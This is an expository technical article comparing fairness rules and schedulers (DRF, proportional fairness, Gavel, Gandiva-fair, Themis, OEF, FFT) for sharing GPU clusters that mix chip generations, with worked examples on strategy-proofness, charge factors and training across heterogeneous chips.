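*Enhanced Cluster Computing Performance through Proportional Fairness* (Bonald and Roberts, 2014) gives a short proof that dominant-resource fairness is strategy-proof. Suppose user A lies about its needs. If the common dominant share stays the same or falls, A holds no more of its real dominant resource than before and can't run more tasks. If the common share rises, every honest user gets more of everything, including the resource that ran out before, so less of that resource remains for A. In the example, if A claims that its tasks need 2 CPUs each, it receives 4.5 CPUs and 9 GB, enough for only 2.25 of its real tasks instead of the 3 it could run by being honest.

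Other plausible rules fail at least one of these tests. Asset fairness, for example, equalises the sum of each user's shares. Ghodsi and colleagues apply it to a cluster with 70 CPUs and 70 GB, where one user's tasks each need 2 CPUs and 2 GB and the other's each need 1 CPU and 2 GB. The first user can run 15 tasks and the second 20. The first user then holds only 43% of each resource and would be better off with half the cluster to itself.

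### Old and new chips as substitutes

Chips of different generations don't fit the assumptions behind DRF. The argument has five steps:

1. DRF assumes that a task needs its resources in fixed proportions, so extra memory is worthless without extra CPUs. Economists call these Leontief preferences.
2. Under that assumption, a user's dominant share rises and falls exactly with the number of tasks they can run. This is why it makes sense to equalise dominant shares, and the proofs above depend on it.
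3. A job that can run on either an old or a new chip doesn't need both. Its speed is the sum of what its old chips do and what its new chips do.
4. The speed-up from a new chip varies between jobs.
5. So no list of fixed requirements describes such a job, and equal dominant shares no longer mean that users are doing equally well by any standard they would recognise.

Sun, Le and colleagues (2018) set out the problem in *Fair Allocation of Heterogeneous and Interchangeable Resources*. For step 3, Mo, Xu and Lau (2024) point out in *Optimal Resource Efficiency with Fairness in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* that a job that needs network bandwidth can't run without it, whereas a training job can run on any type of GPU at some speed. Their tests also support step 4. An RTX 3090 trained VGG, an image-recognition network, 1.39 times as fast as the slowest GPU they tested, and an LSTM, a type of network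 often used for text, 2.15 times as fast. Step 3 is the easiest to dispute, because some jobs have to run as one tightly connected whole and can't use an arbitrary mixture of chips.

To see what goes wrong, suppose two groups with unlimited work share a cluster of 1,000 old chips and 1,000 new ones. New chips run the image group's jobs 1.5 times as fast as old chips and the language group's jobs 3 times as fast. The table gives each group's speed as the number of old chips that would match it on that group's own work.

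| How the cluster divides the chips | Image group's chips | Language group's chips | Image group's speed | Language group's speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half of each generation to each group | 500 old, 500 new | 500 old, 500 new | 1,250 | 2,000 |
| DRF, each generation a separate resource | 500 new | 500 new | 750 | 1,500 |
| Equal chip counts, image group gets the old chips | 1,000 old | 1,000 new | 1,000 | 3,000 |
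| Equal chip counts, image group gets the new chips | 1,000 new | 1,000 old | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| New chip counts as 2, image group gets old chips first | 1,000 old, 250 new | 750 new | 1,375 | 2,250 |
| New chip counts as 2, image group gets new chips first | 750 new | 1,000 old, 250 new | 1,125 | 1,750 |

#### Each generation as a separate resource

If the scheduler treats old and new chips as unrelated resources, each group has to specify which kind its tasks need. Both groups run faster on new chips, so both request those, and DRF divides the new chips equally and leaves all 1,000 old ones idle. There is no sharing incentive, because each group would run faster with a private half of the cluster. The result isn't Pareto efficient, because using the idle chips would help both groups. DRF also isn't strategy-proof here, because the image group can claim that its jobs run only on old chips,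 get all 1,000 of them, and raise its speed from 750 to 1,000. *AlloX* (Le, Sun and colleagues, 2020), a paper on scheduling for mixed clusters, describes the same failure for CPUs and GPUs.

The managers could instead require every group to request old and new chips in equal numbers. DRF then gives each group half of each generation, which is safe but wasteful. If the image group traded 250 of its new chips for 500 of the language group's old ones, the image group's speed would rise to 1,375 and the language group's to 2,250. Mo and colleagues measured this kind of waste in a two-user comparison, where the cluster's total training throughput was about 10% lower under max-min fairness than under the scheduler they propose.

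#### All chips in one pool

Pooling all 2,000 chips avoids leaving any idle, but a rule that only counts chips doesn't determine which ones each group should have. The third and fourth rows of the table both give each group half the chips, yet the language group runs at 3,000 in one and 1,000 in the other.

Adding a conversion weight does not guarantee a good allocation. If a new chip counts as two old ones, the pool contains 3,000 units and each group is entitled to 1,500. The last two rows both give each group exactly that amount, but both groups do better than with a private half of the cluster in one row and worse in the other. A scheduler that gives out whichever chips are free could produce either result.

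#### Why a cleverer rule doesn't solve it

The scheduler could choose the better row if it knew each group's speed-up, but the groups would then have a reason to lie about it. Sun and colleagues prove that when speed-ups differ, no rule can combine strategy-proofness, the sharing incentive and Pareto efficiency. Le and colleagues prove the same result with a two-user example, and the same steps work for the image and language groups.

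The image group gains less from new chips than the language group does, so Pareto efficiency and the sharing incentive together require it to have all the old chips and some new ones. It needs at least 167 new chips to match its private half, and it can have at most 333 because the language group needs at least 667 to match its own.

Now suppose the image group claims a speed-up of just under 3. Its private half of the cluster would then be worth almost 2,000, so the rule would have to give it nearly 333 new chips. The group gains nothing by lying only if it already gets that many when it tells the truth. Similarly, the language group could claim a speed-up of just over 1.5, and the rule would then have to give it nearly 833 new chips. A strategy-proof rule would therefore have to give the two groups about 1,167 new chips in total, but only 1,000 exist.

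Ordinary max-min fairness does work when every job has the same speed-up on the newer chips, because one conversion weight is then exactly right and the two generations can be treated as one resource. Judging by the GB300's benchmark results, a cluster that only trains large language models might come close to this, but one that also runs models for customers would not.

### Servers of different sizes

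DRF's original model treats the cluster as one large machine, but the servers in real clusters have different amounts of each resource. Wang, Li and Liang (2013) deal with this in *Dominant Resource Fairness in Cloud Computing Systems with Heterogeneous Servers*. One Google cluster in their data had about 12,000 servers in ten configurations.

In their example, one server has 2 CPUs and 12 GB of memory, and the other has 12 CPUs and 2 GB. One user's tasks each need 0.2 CPUs and 1 GB, and the other user's need 1 CPU and 0.2 GB. Applying DRF to each server separately lets each user run six tasks in total. On the server with few CPUs, both users' dominant resource is CPUs, so each gets one CPU, which is enough for five of the memory-heavy tasks or one of the CPU-heavy ones. On the other server, both users' dominant resource is memory, and the task counts are reversed. If each user had the whole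 server that suits their tasks, each would run ten.

Their rule, DRFH, measures each user's dominant share against the whole cluster rather than one server, then maximizes the smallest share within each server's capacity. In the example, it gives each user the server that suits them, with a dominant share of 5/7. DRFH is envy-free, strategy-proof and Pareto efficient. The sharing incentive is harder to define, because there are infinitely many ways to split unlike servers evenly. Each user could take half of each server, or the two could divide the servers unevenly and still get 7 CPUs and 7 GB each. Wang and colleagues therefore compare DRFH with a private set of servers drawn at random from the same mixture, and test the comparison by simulation rather than proving a result.

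DRFH handles servers that hold different amounts of the same resources. Nvidia's H100 and H200, which differ mainly in memory, come close to this case. But DRFH assumes that a task needs the same resources on every server, so it doesn't handle chips that work at different speeds. If managers count chips, an old chip counts the same as a new one. If they count a new chip as 2.5 units of compute, that weight applies to everyone's jobs, which brings back the problem with pooling. If they treat the generations as two resources, every task has to need some of both, because Wang and colleagues assume that each task uses every resource.

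### The case for proportional fairness

Bonald and Roberts argue that DRF is the wrong choice even when all chips are the same, and they prefer proportional fairness, which network engineers have long used to share bandwidth. Proportional fairness chooses the division that maximizes the sum of the logarithms of users' task counts. Equivalently, if you move from that division to any other, the users' percentage gains and losses never add up to more than zero.

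In the cluster with 9 CPUs and 18 GB, proportional fairness gives A 4.09 tasks and B 1.64, compared with 3 and 2 under DRF. The proportionally fair allocation uses all the CPUs and memory. Switching to DRF would reduce A's tasks by 27% and increase B's by only 22%.

One complaint about DRF is that resources that aren't scarce affect the result. In the example, only CPUs run out, yet A gets 3 and B gets 6 because DRF counts A's memory use against A. If the cluster had 36 GB of memory, each user would get 4.5 CPUs. DRF does split a resource equally when it is everyone's dominant resource, which *An Efficient and Fair Multi-Resource Allocation Mechanism for Heterogeneous Servers* (2017) lists among the essential fairness properties. But DRF doesn't guarantee an equal split of the only resource that has run out.

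The other complaint is about speed. Bonald and Roberts simulated clusters where jobs arrive at random and leave when they finish. Proportional fairness did slightly better than DRF when demand for the resources was balanced, and much better for jobs that mainly used the less busy resource. Suppose CPUs are close to overloaded, memory is not, and CPU-heavy and memory-heavy jobs each need ten times as much of their main resource as of the other. By the paper's approximation, DRF runs both types at the same speed, while proportional fairness runs the memory-heavy jobs about ten times as fast and barely slows the others. Bonald and Roberts acknowledge that such simple examples don't prove proportional fairness is always better.

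#### The reply

The main argument for DRF is that proportional fairness isn't strategy-proof. If B claims that its tasks need 2 GB instead of 1, proportional fairness gives it enough for 1.8 tasks instead of 1.64. B gains most by claiming 4 GB, which gets it enough for 2.25 tasks. Ghodsi and colleagues rejected an equivalent rule for this reason. They also note that under it, a user's allocation can shrink when someone else leaves the cluster, which could happen every time a job finishes.

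Bonald and Roberts answer that such lies are risky. If B goes too far and claims 6 GB, it gets only 1.5 tasks, fewer than if it had told the truth. The best lie depends on what everyone else is running, which a user normally doesn't know. In their simulation of a permanent job competing with others that came and went, lies tuned for one, two or five competitors gained nothing. In *Multi-Resource Fairness*, Bonald and Roberts (2015) add that with two users a lie can never gain more than 50%. They also prove that a Pareto-efficient rule that ignores how users divide their work into tasks cannot both be strategy-proof and always split a single scarce resource equally.

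This answer is convincing for a large cluster with constant turnover, but less so for a few research groups that share chips for months. Mo and colleagues note that training jobs often run for hours or days, and cite a finding that about 90% of jobs in Alibaba's clusters are repeated searches for good training settings. Groups in that position could learn what their neighbours run and which lies would benefit them.

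#### Proportional fairness with two generations

Proportional fairness works better than DRF when chips can substitute for each other. In *Capturing Resource Tradeoffs in Fair Multi-Resource Allocation*, Zarchy, Hay and Schapira (2015) study users who can run the same task on different mixtures of resources. They show that proportional fairness, which they call Nash bargaining, keeps the sharing incentive, envy-freeness and Pareto efficiency, although it isn't strategy-proof.

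For the two groups with mixed chips, it gives the image group all 1,000 old chips and 167 new ones, for a speed of 1,250, and the language group 833 new chips, for a speed of 2,500. The result is the same as if both groups had equal budgets and a new chip cost 1.5 times as much as an old one. All of the gain over an even split goes to the language group, because the price equals the image group's speed-up and so the image group gains nothing by trading. If the image group claimed a speed-up of 2.9, the price would rise to 2.9 and the group's real speed would rise to about 1,490.

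Sun and colleagues propose a rule that works with budgets and prices of this kind. In a simulation with four users sharing CPUs, GPUs and memory, it finished about 30% more jobs than the best existing rules. They deliberately gave up strategy-proofness and built tools that measure each job's speed on each type of processor, so the scheduler doesn't have to rely on users' reports. This prevents the simplest lies, but a user could still write a job to run badly on old chips, much as the search company's users ran pointless loops to look busy.

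## Fair shares measured by throughput

With data on how fast each job runs on each type of chip, a scheduler can compare users by the work they get done instead of the chips they hold. It then doesn't need one conversion weight for all jobs, because each job has its own. *Heterogeneity-Aware Cluster Scheduling Policies for Deep Learning Workloads* (Narayanan, Santhanam and colleagues, 2020) describes Gavel, a scheduler built on this idea. Designers of later schedulers often test against it.

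### How Gavel calculates a share

Gavel starts with a table of job speeds. In one of the paper's examples, three training jobs share two Nvidia chips, a V100 and a much older K80. The table gives each job's speed on each chip in iterations per second, where an iteration is one update of the model on a small batch of data.

| Job | Speed on the V100 | Speed on the K80 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4 | 1 |
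| B | 3 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 1 |

The scheduler has to fill in a second table of the same shape, with the fraction of time each job spends on each type of chip. Together the two tables give a job's effective throughput, which is its average speed over the mix of chips it gets:

**effective throughput = sum over chip types of (speed on that type × fraction of time on it)**

If job A spent 20% of its time on the V100 and 50% on the K80, its effective throughput would be 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 iterations per second. The fractions have to obey three constraints:

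- No fraction can be below 0 or above 1.
- Each job's fractions add up to at most 1, because a job can't run in two places at once.
- The jobs on one type of chip can't together use more chips than the cluster has of that type.

Gavel then applies max-min fairness to speed. Raw iterations per second are a poor basis for this, because one model's iteration can involve far more work than another's. So Gavel divides each job's effective throughput by what the job would get from equal time on every chip, and chooses the time fractions that make the smallest ratio as large as possible. Users entitled to more get a larger weight. The problem is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly.

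For the three jobs, an equal split means a third of each chip's time. That gives A 5/3 iterations per second, B 4/3 and C 1. Suppose every job can have r times its equal split:

1. Job A gains the most from the V100 and runs only there. It needs 5r/3 iterations per second at a speed of 4, which takes 5r/12 of the V100's time.
2. Job C gains the least, so it mostly uses the K80. Running there all the time would give it a speed of 1. Each unit of time it moves to the V100 adds 1, so it needs r − 1 of the V100's time, which leaves r − 1 of the K80's time free.
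3. Job B takes the free K80 time and makes up the rest on the V100, which takes r/9 + 1/3 of the V100's time.
4. The three V100 fractions add up to 1, so r = 12/11.

| Job | Time on the V100 | Time on the K80 | Effective throughput | Speed with an equal split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5/11 | 0 | 1.82 | 1.67 |
| B | 5/11 | 1/11 | 1.45 | 1.33 |
| C | 1/11 | 10/11 | 1.09 | 1.00 |

Every job runs about 9% faster than it would with a third of each chip. Gavel's max-min rule always satisfies the sharing incentive because it can choose the equal split, so its best allocation can't be worse.

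Mo and colleagues use the same case, with the speeds in a different order, to argue that Gavel isn't Pareto efficient. If C used the K80 all the time and only 1/22 of the V100, it would run as fast as before, and B could run 3% faster. But Narayanan and colleagues state that their max-min policies are Pareto efficient once a further step has handed out whatever the first solution leaves over. Both can be right, because Mo and colleagues' version keeps C busy for 104.5% of the time, which only a tenant with several jobs could manage. If A, B and C are tenants with plenty of jobs each, the second constraint disappears and all three can gain about 10%.

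Gavel turns the fractions into a timetable by working in short rounds, usually six minutes long, and giving priority in each round to the jobs furthest behind their targets. On a real cluster of 48 GPUs from three generations, the average job took 3.6 hours under Gavel, compared with 5.0 under a policy that equalised chip time regardless of type. In simulations of 108 GPUs, the improvement was as much as 3.5 times. The method also works for quotas. Narayanan and colleagues gave three departments weights of 1, 2 and 3 on a small mixed cluster, and found that permanently splitting the chips between them produced about 17% less total throughput than Gavel did.

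### Trading old chips for new ones

Tenants can get a similar gain by swapping chips. Suppose a cluster has 10 old chips and 10 new ones. New chips run tenant X's jobs 1.2 times as fast as old ones and tenant Y's jobs 3 times as fast. With half of each type, X's share is as fast as 5 + 5 × 1.2 = 11 old chips and Y's is as fast as 5 + 5 × 3 = 20. If X trades 2.5 of its new chips for Y's 5 old ones, X's speed rises to 10 + 2.5 × 1.2 = 13 and Y's to 7.5 × 3 = 22.5.

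In that trade, each new chip was exchanged for 2 old ones, but other exchange rates work too. The table assumes that Y always trades away its 5 old chips.

| Old chips paid per new chip | New chips Y receives | X's speed | Y's speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No trade | 0 | 11 | 20 |
| 1.2 | 4.2 | 11 | 27.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 13 | 22.5 |
| 2.1 | 2.4 | 13.1 | 22.1 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 14 | 20 |

Any price between 1.2 and 3 leaves both tenants at least as well off as before. The price only determines who gets the gain.

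*Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters for Deep Learning* (Chaudhary, Ramjee and colleagues, 2020) describes Gandiva-fair, a Microsoft scheduler that automates such trades. It first entitles each user to a proportional share of every generation. Then it repeatedly pairs the user who gains most from new chips with the user who gains least, and moves their jobs. The exchange rate, in old chips per new chip, is the speed-up of the user who gains second most. If there is no such user, the two traders split the gain equally, which for X and Y means a rate of 2.1.

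The paper's main example has 60 K80s, 12 V100s and three users, whose jobs run 1.25, 5 and 6.25 times as fast on a V100 as on a K80. With equal shares of 20 K80s and 4 V100s, the users get throughput equal to 25, 40 and 45 K80s. The third user then trades 20 K80s for the first user's four V100s, a rate of 5 K80s per V100. The first user's throughput rises to 40 and the third's to 50, while the second's stays the same.

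Chaudhary and colleagues chose this price to discourage cheating. At a price of only 1.25 K80s, winning the trade would be very profitable, and the second user could win it by writing jobs that detect a K80 and slow down, so that a V100 looked 6.5 times as fast. Under the second-price rule, that user would win but give up 6.25 K80s for a V100 worth only 5.

In a test of Gandiva-fair with four users on 100 GPUs from three generations, two users' jobs progressed about 30% faster with trading, and the other two users' jobs did no worse. When one user's jobs finished, the scheduler reversed some trades and made new ones. Gandiva-fair trades only for users whose jobs are all alike, such as many copies of one model with different training settings.

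### Finish times, equal speeds and envy

Comparing current speeds ignores the time a job has already spent waiting. Mahajan, Singhvi and colleagues (2019), in *Themis*, found that the median task in one internet company's training jobs ran for 3.75 hours. DRF hands out chips as tasks finish, so a newcomer can wait a long time for its share. Their scheduler, Themis, aims instead at finish-time fairness, which it measures for each job as:

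**ρ = finishing time in the shared cluster ÷ finishing time alone on 1/N of the cluster**

In Themis, ρ is the time a job takes to finish on the shared cluster divided by the time it would take on its own 1/N of the cluster, where N is the average number of competing users. Suppose a job would take 10 hours on its own share. If it waits 4 hours and then runs at twice that speed, it finishes after 9 hours and ρ is 0.9. If it waits 8 hours, it finishes after 13 hours and ρ is 1.3, so its owner would have been better off with a private cluster the size of that share. The sharing incentive requires ρ to be 1 or below, and Themis tries to make the largest ρ as small as possible.

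It does this by auction. Chips come with 10-minute leases, and when leases expire, the fifth of users with the worst ρ bid for the free chips by reporting what their ρ would be with each possible set. The scheduler finds the proportionally fair division, then withholds some of each winner's chips according to how much its presence hurts the other bidders. This removes the gain from lying but leaves some chips over, which go at random to users outside the auction. Mahajan and colleagues prove that a single auction is strategy-proof, envy-free and Pareto efficient but lacks the sharing incentive. Repeated auctions bring as many users as possible to a ρ of 1 or below, but don't guarantee it for everyone.

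Themis doesn't account for chip generations. All 64 GPUs in its test cluster were K80s, and its simulated "heterogeneous" cluster mixed machines with different numbers of GPUs. But ρ extends easily to mixed chips because it is a ratio of times and needs no common unit. Narayanan and colleagues put each job's speed on each chip into the formula, and in simulation this cut the average ρ by a factor of 2.8 relative to a version that ignored chip types. If all jobs start together, ρ is the speed a job would get with an equal split divided by the speed it actually gets, so this rule and Gavel's max-min rule agree.

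OEF, a scheduler that Mo and colleagues proposed in 2024, has two modes. The mode for users who might cheat gives every user the same speed, measured as the number of the slowest chips that would match it, and makes that speed as high as possible. The mode for users who won't cheat maximises the sum of all users' speeds, on the condition that no user would be faster with another user's chips.

The next table applies these rules to the previous section's image and language groups, whose speed-ups are 1.5 and 3. The groups share 1,000 chips of each generation, and the language group has all the chips that the image group doesn't. Both groups have plenty of separate jobs.

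| Rule | Image group's chips | Image group's speed | Language group's speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half of each generation | 500 old, 500 new | 1,250 | 2,000 |
| Gavel | 1,000 old, 259 new | 1,389 | 2,222 |
| Gandiva-fair | 1,000 old, 278 new | 1,417 | 2,167 |
| OEF, equal speeds | 1,000 old, 444 new | 1,667 | 1,667 |
| OEF, no envy | 1,000 old, 167 new | 1,250 | 2,500 |

Gavel raises both groups' speeds by 11%. Gandiva-fair splits the gain from each traded chip equally. OEF's equal-speed mode leaves the language group worse off than it would be with its own half of the cluster, so it would have a good reason to leave. OEF's no-envy mode gives the language group all the gain, the same division as proportional fairness. Its total is the highest in the table, but the total counts one old chip's worth of image work as equal to one old chip's worth of language work, and the image group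 might not agree.

Mo and colleagues' summary table lists OEF as having all four fairness properties, but neither of its two modes has them all. Both modes are Pareto efficient. The equal-speed mode is also strategy-proof, and the no-envy mode is also envy-free and satisfies the sharing incentive. Mo and colleagues prove that no rule with the highest possible efficiency can combine strategy-proofness with either envy-freeness or the sharing incentive.

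### Schedulers that count the cost of moving

Gavel assumes that moving jobs between chips takes little time, and for the models in its tests, saving and reloading took less than 5 seconds. Models have grown since then. *Fast and Fair Training for Deep Learning in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (Mo, Xu and Lau, 2025) measured 107 GB of saved state for a job training a language model with 6.7 billion parameters. That state has to cross the network whenever the job changes machines.

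They also object to effective throughput because it records how much time a job spends on each chip but not the order. Suppose two identical jobs each need 16 passes through their data, and one GPU does 8 passes a minute while the other does 1. Sharing both GPUs equally gives each job 4.5 passes a minute, so both finish after 3.56 minutes. If one job instead runs on the fast GPU while the other starts on the slow GPU and moves over when the first finishes, they take 2 and 3.75 minutes. This lowers the average by about 19% with only one move. However, the second job finishes slightly later than with the equal split, so its ρ is 1.05 although it is identical to the first.

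The paper's own scheduler, FFT, assigns each job a single type of chip each round. It favours short jobs and penalises moving a job to another type. To stop large jobs from starving, it estimates how far each job has fallen behind where it would be under a max-min scheduler, and raises the job's priority accordingly. Every job provably runs for at least one round within a constant time of arriving, which is a much weaker guarantee than the sharing incentive. In the paper's test, 70% of jobs had a ρ below 1, compared with 38% under Gavel.

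Other schedulers adjust jobs as well as chip allocations. Sia reassigns chips in every round to maximise goodput, a measure of useful training progress, and can change a job's batch size as it does so. FFT leaves batch sizes unchanged to protect the trained model's accuracy. *OAK* (2026) builds on Sia and accounts for restart overhead and how long jobs have waited, both of which it criticises Gavel for omitting.

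The table compares the tests on real clusters.

| Scheduler | Test cluster | Compared with | Reported gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gavel | 48 GPUs, three generations | Equal chip time; Gandiva | Average job 1.4 times as fast; a batch of 100 jobs 1.2 times as fast |
| Gandiva-fair | 100 GPUs, three generations | The same scheduler without trading | About 30% for two of four users |
| Themis | 64 GPUs, one generation | Gandiva, Tiresias, Optimus, SLAQ | Largest ρ lower by a factor of 1.75 to 3.25 |
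| OEF, equal speeds | 24 GPUs, one generation | Gavel, Gandiva-fair | Up to 10% more throughput |
| OEF, no envy | 24 GPUs, one generation | Gavel, Gandiva-fair | Up to 32% more throughput |
| FFT | 36 GPUs, three generations | Gavel, AlloX, Tiresias, PAL | Average job 1.4 to 5.2 times as fast |

These gains can't be multiplied together or ranked, because each team chose its own jobs and ran its own versions of the rival schedulers. FFT's gain is 5.2 times over AlloX, which never moves a job once it has started, but 1.37 to 1.46 times over Gavel. OEF was tested on three GPU models from a single generation, Nvidia's RTX 30 series, although their speeds differed by as much as a factor of two on some jobs. About 20 percentage points of OEF's 32% gain come from the sharing rule, and the rest comes from placing jobs on machines more carefully.

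### Lying about speed, and the cost of checking

All these rules depend on knowing how fast each job runs on each chip, and users can gain by giving false figures. Under Gavel, if the image group claims a speed-up of 2.9 instead of 1.5, it gets 330 new chips instead of 259. Its real speed rises from 1,389 to 1,496, and the language group's falls from 2,222 to 2,009. The language group can also gain by understating its speed-up. Narayanan and colleagues leave this problem to future work, citing the proof that no rule for interchangeable chips can have every property they want.

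Gandiva-fair's second price only protects against cheating by users buying new chips. Mo and colleagues show that a seller can still cheat. In their example, three users have speed-ups of 2, 3 and 4, but the first claims 2.8. This raises the price in the first user's trade with the second from 2.5 to 2.9 and increases the first user's real speed by about 3%.

OEF's equal-speed mode is meant to prevent this. If the image group exaggerates its speed-up, the scheduler calculates that it needs fewer chips to keep up, and its real speed falls. When Mo and colleagues had one of four users exaggerate, that user's throughput fell and the honest users' throughput rose. But their definition of strategy-proofness is considerably weaker than the name suggests, because it covers only claims at least as high as the truth. If the language group claims a speed-up of 2 instead of 3, the equal-speed rule gives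 it 714 new chips instead of 556, and its real speed rises from 1,667 to 2,143.

The most practical way to deal with users who misreport their speeds is to measure the speeds instead of asking for them. Gandiva-fair records how fast jobs run during their normal work, so a user who wants to look slow on a chip has to be slow on it. A seller who lies therefore loses throughput. In Mo and colleagues' example, the first user ends up with the old chip and would have to run slowly on it all the time to keep up the pretence. A short trial run gives less protection, since a program may be able to recognise the trial and run differently afterwards. OEF measures only a few batches, on a sample job that the user selects.

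Themis instead relies on its auction to discourage lying. In a simulation with eight identical users, one lied about how much its speed depended on getting the best machine. It gained nothing, and once it exaggerated by more than 34%, it lost a large part of its chips. In both this test and OEF's, the researchers chose the lies themselves using simple strategies, and real users competing for scarce chips might find better ones.

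Measuring throughput adds little overhead. FFT's trial runs took at most 0.8% of total training time, and Gandiva-fair adds no extra work because it measures jobs that are already running. Schedulers can also estimate speeds they haven't measured. *GOGH* (2025) describes a system that predicts a new job's speed on each type of GPU from similar jobs and similar GPUs, then corrects the prediction as the job runs. Its errors were as low as 5%. When measurements were wrong by up to 20%, OEF's throughput was about 3% off its target, and errors of that size in Themis's estimates raised the largest ρ by about 11%. A bigger difficulty is that measurements are useful only if a job behaves consistently, so they help less when a user changes models every day.

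### How real clusters charge for mixed chips

Many clusters charge different rates for different chips instead of measuring each job's throughput. Slurm, a scheduler used by many universities and national laboratories, lets administrators set a billing weight for each resource, including each type of GPU. By default, a job's charge is the weighted sum of the resources it uses. Administrators can instead charge for only the largest weighted amount on each machine, which is similar to DRF. The charges count against the user's quota and can lower the priority of later jobs. National computing centres often publish similar rates as charge factors, which convert an hour on each type of machine into a common unit.

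Kueue, which manages job queues on Kubernetes clusters, doesn't need a rate. Administrators define a "resource flavour" for each type of chip and give each team a separate quota of each flavour. This amounts to the equal split in the table, without the gains from trade. Teams can borrow one another's unused quota, and *Queue-Theoretic Admission Control for Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters* (2026) identifies DRF as the theoretical basis of Kueue's rule for sharing it fairly. The rule compares how much of each resource teams have borrowed, so if old and new GPUs count as the same resource, a borrowed old one counts as much as a borrowed new one.

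A computing centre could adopt Epoch AI's published conversion into H100-equivalents as a charge factor. By peak 8-bit speed, a GB300 counts as about 2.5 H100s, so a user with a budget of 10,000 H100-hours could have 4,000 GB300-hours instead. The Llama 2 fine-tuning benchmark runs nearly 5 times as fast on a GB300, so those 4,000 hours would do the work of almost 20,000 H100-hours. For a job that runs only 1.5 times as fast, they would do the work of 6,000, and the user would be better off staying on the H100s. Switching gets more work done only when a job's speed-up exceeds the charge factor.

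Charge factors therefore avoid much of the problem of users lying about speed-ups, because nobody has to report one. Users choose the chips that give them the most work for their budget. In the previous section, counting a new chip as two old ones could help or hurt the image and language groups, depending on which chips the scheduler gave them. With equal budgets and a new chip charged at twice the rate of an old one, the groups would choose the better division, because the image group would choose the old chips first.

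Any factor between 1.5 and 3 would sort the two groups this way, although a higher one favours the image group. At a factor of 1.2, both groups want only new chips, and their budgets would cover 1,833 of them when the cluster has 1,000. The old chips then sit idle while people queue for the new ones. At a factor of 4, both groups want the old chips first. Administrators can watch the queues and adjust the factor, but they must keep doing so because the right range changes whenever the mix of jobs changes or a new generation arrives.

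## Workloads that can be split and workloads that cannot

Trading chips and charging different rates for them work well for a group with many small jobs, because each job can go wherever it runs best. A group with one large job may have no use for the chips on offer. In the previous section, Gavel allocated 1,000 old chips and 259 new ones to the image group. That mix works well for hundreds of separate jobs, but a group training one model on 1,200 chips at once might get little from it.

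A divisible workload can split into parts that run on separate machines with little communication. An indivisible workload has to run as one tightly connected job, with all its parts running at once. Few real workloads are purely one or the other, and what usually matters is the size of the smallest piece that can run alone:

- A hyperparameter sweep trains the same model many times with different settings, such as the learning rate. The runs exchange nothing, so the smallest piece is one run.
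- Synthetic data generation uses an existing model to write training text for another. Every prompt is independent, but a large model doesn't fit on one chip, so the smallest piece is the set of chips that holds one copy of the model.
- In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, known as rollouts, and a trainer updates the model according to how well they went. The rollouts are independent of each other. The update is not, and the machines that produce rollouts need a fresh copy of the model every so often.
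- In synchronous pretraining, every chip works on part of the same batch of data. The chips then combine their results, update the model and start the next batch together. The smallest piece is the whole job.

### Waiting for the slowest chip

Suppose a company has 1,000 old chips that each process one training example per second and 1,000 new chips that each process 2.5. Together they can in theory process 3,500 examples per second, so 14,000 examples should take 4 seconds.

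With a divisible workload, each chip can take another example whenever it finishes one, so nobody needs to know in advance how fast any chip is.

Synchronous pretraining usually gives every chip an equal share of the batch, here 7 examples. The new chips finish in 2.8 seconds and wait another 4.2 seconds for the old ones. The whole cluster processes 2,000 examples per second, as if every chip were old. The new chips alone would process 2,500, so the company would do better to leave the old ones out. With equal shares, adding old chips to 1,000 new ones speeds up the job only if more than 1,500 old chips are added.

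The remedy is to give each chip work in proportion to its speed, so that all the chips finish together. This requires a good estimate of the speed ratio, as the last two rows of the table show. The fractions are averages over many batches, and the table leaves out the time chips spend communicating.

| Arrangement | Examples per old chip | Examples per new chip | Seconds per batch | Examples per second |
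| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New chips alone | 0 | 14 | 5.6 | 2,500 |
| Equal shares | 7 | 7 | 7 | 2,000 |
| New chips get 2.5 times as much | 4 | 10 | 4 | 3,500 |
| New chips get 2 times as much | 4.7 | 9.3 | 4.7 | 3,000 |
| New chips get 3 times as much | 3.5 | 10.5 | 4.2 | 3,333 |

### Training across generations in practice

Large models don't fit on one chip, so engineers also have to divide the model. One common method, pipeline parallelism, puts a few of the model's layers on each group of chips and passes the data from group to group. Engineers can balance a mixed cluster by giving the faster chips more layers.

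Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ETH*, tested two systems that do this on mixtures of Huawei's Ascend 910B2 and 910B3 chips, whose speeds differ by a factor of only 1.2. For a model with 350 million parameters, the slowest chip took about 1.3 times as long as the fastest. For one with 175 billion, it took about 1.9 times as long, which left up to 32% of the computing power idle.

One reason is that every layer takes up memory, and the 910B2 has no more memory than the 910B3, so it can't hold the extra layers that its speed would justify. The other is that layers are large units. If a model has 40 layers and the pipeline has eight stages, each stage holds five, and moving one layer changes a stage's work by 20%.

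ETH varies the amount of data instead. It builds several pipelines, each with a complete copy of the model, and gives the faster ones more examples. This takes no extra memory, because each pipeline processes its examples in small groups. In a test with a 13-billion-parameter model, the slowest chip took 1.09 to 1.17 times as long as the fastest. In the main tests on Ascend chips, with batches of 1,024 examples, ETH trained 1.2 to 2 times as fast as the two earlier systems. The advantage almost disappears when the batch has only four examples, but real batches are much bigger. The Chinese language model DeepSeek-V3 used a batch size at least 251 times its number of layers.

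Guo, Daudjee and colleagues (2025) worked with Nvidia chips whose speeds differ much more. Their system, Zorse, can give GPUs in the same stage different amounts of data, and it moves parts of the model to ordinary computer memory when the GPUs don't need them. The table gives the share of peak speed that Zorse and three other systems reached on models with 7 to 65 billion parameters.

| Cluster | Zorse | Other systems |
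| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 H100s and 16 A100s | 52–63% | 11–51% |
| 8 A100s, 16 A10Gs, 16 V100s and 24 T4s | 34–43% | 8–29% |
| 16 A10Gs, 16 V100s and 96 T4s in two cloud regions | 15–39% | 8–26% |

Some of the other systems also ran out of memory on the larger models. Utilisation in the first row compares well with the 30% to 50% typical of large uniform runs, although 20 GPUs are much easier to keep busy than 20,000. Guo and colleagues also trained on each type of GPU separately, and found that utilisation was similar to what the same GPUs reached in the mixture. Utilisation in the third row is lower because the GPUs have at most 24 GB of memory each and the link between the regions is slow.

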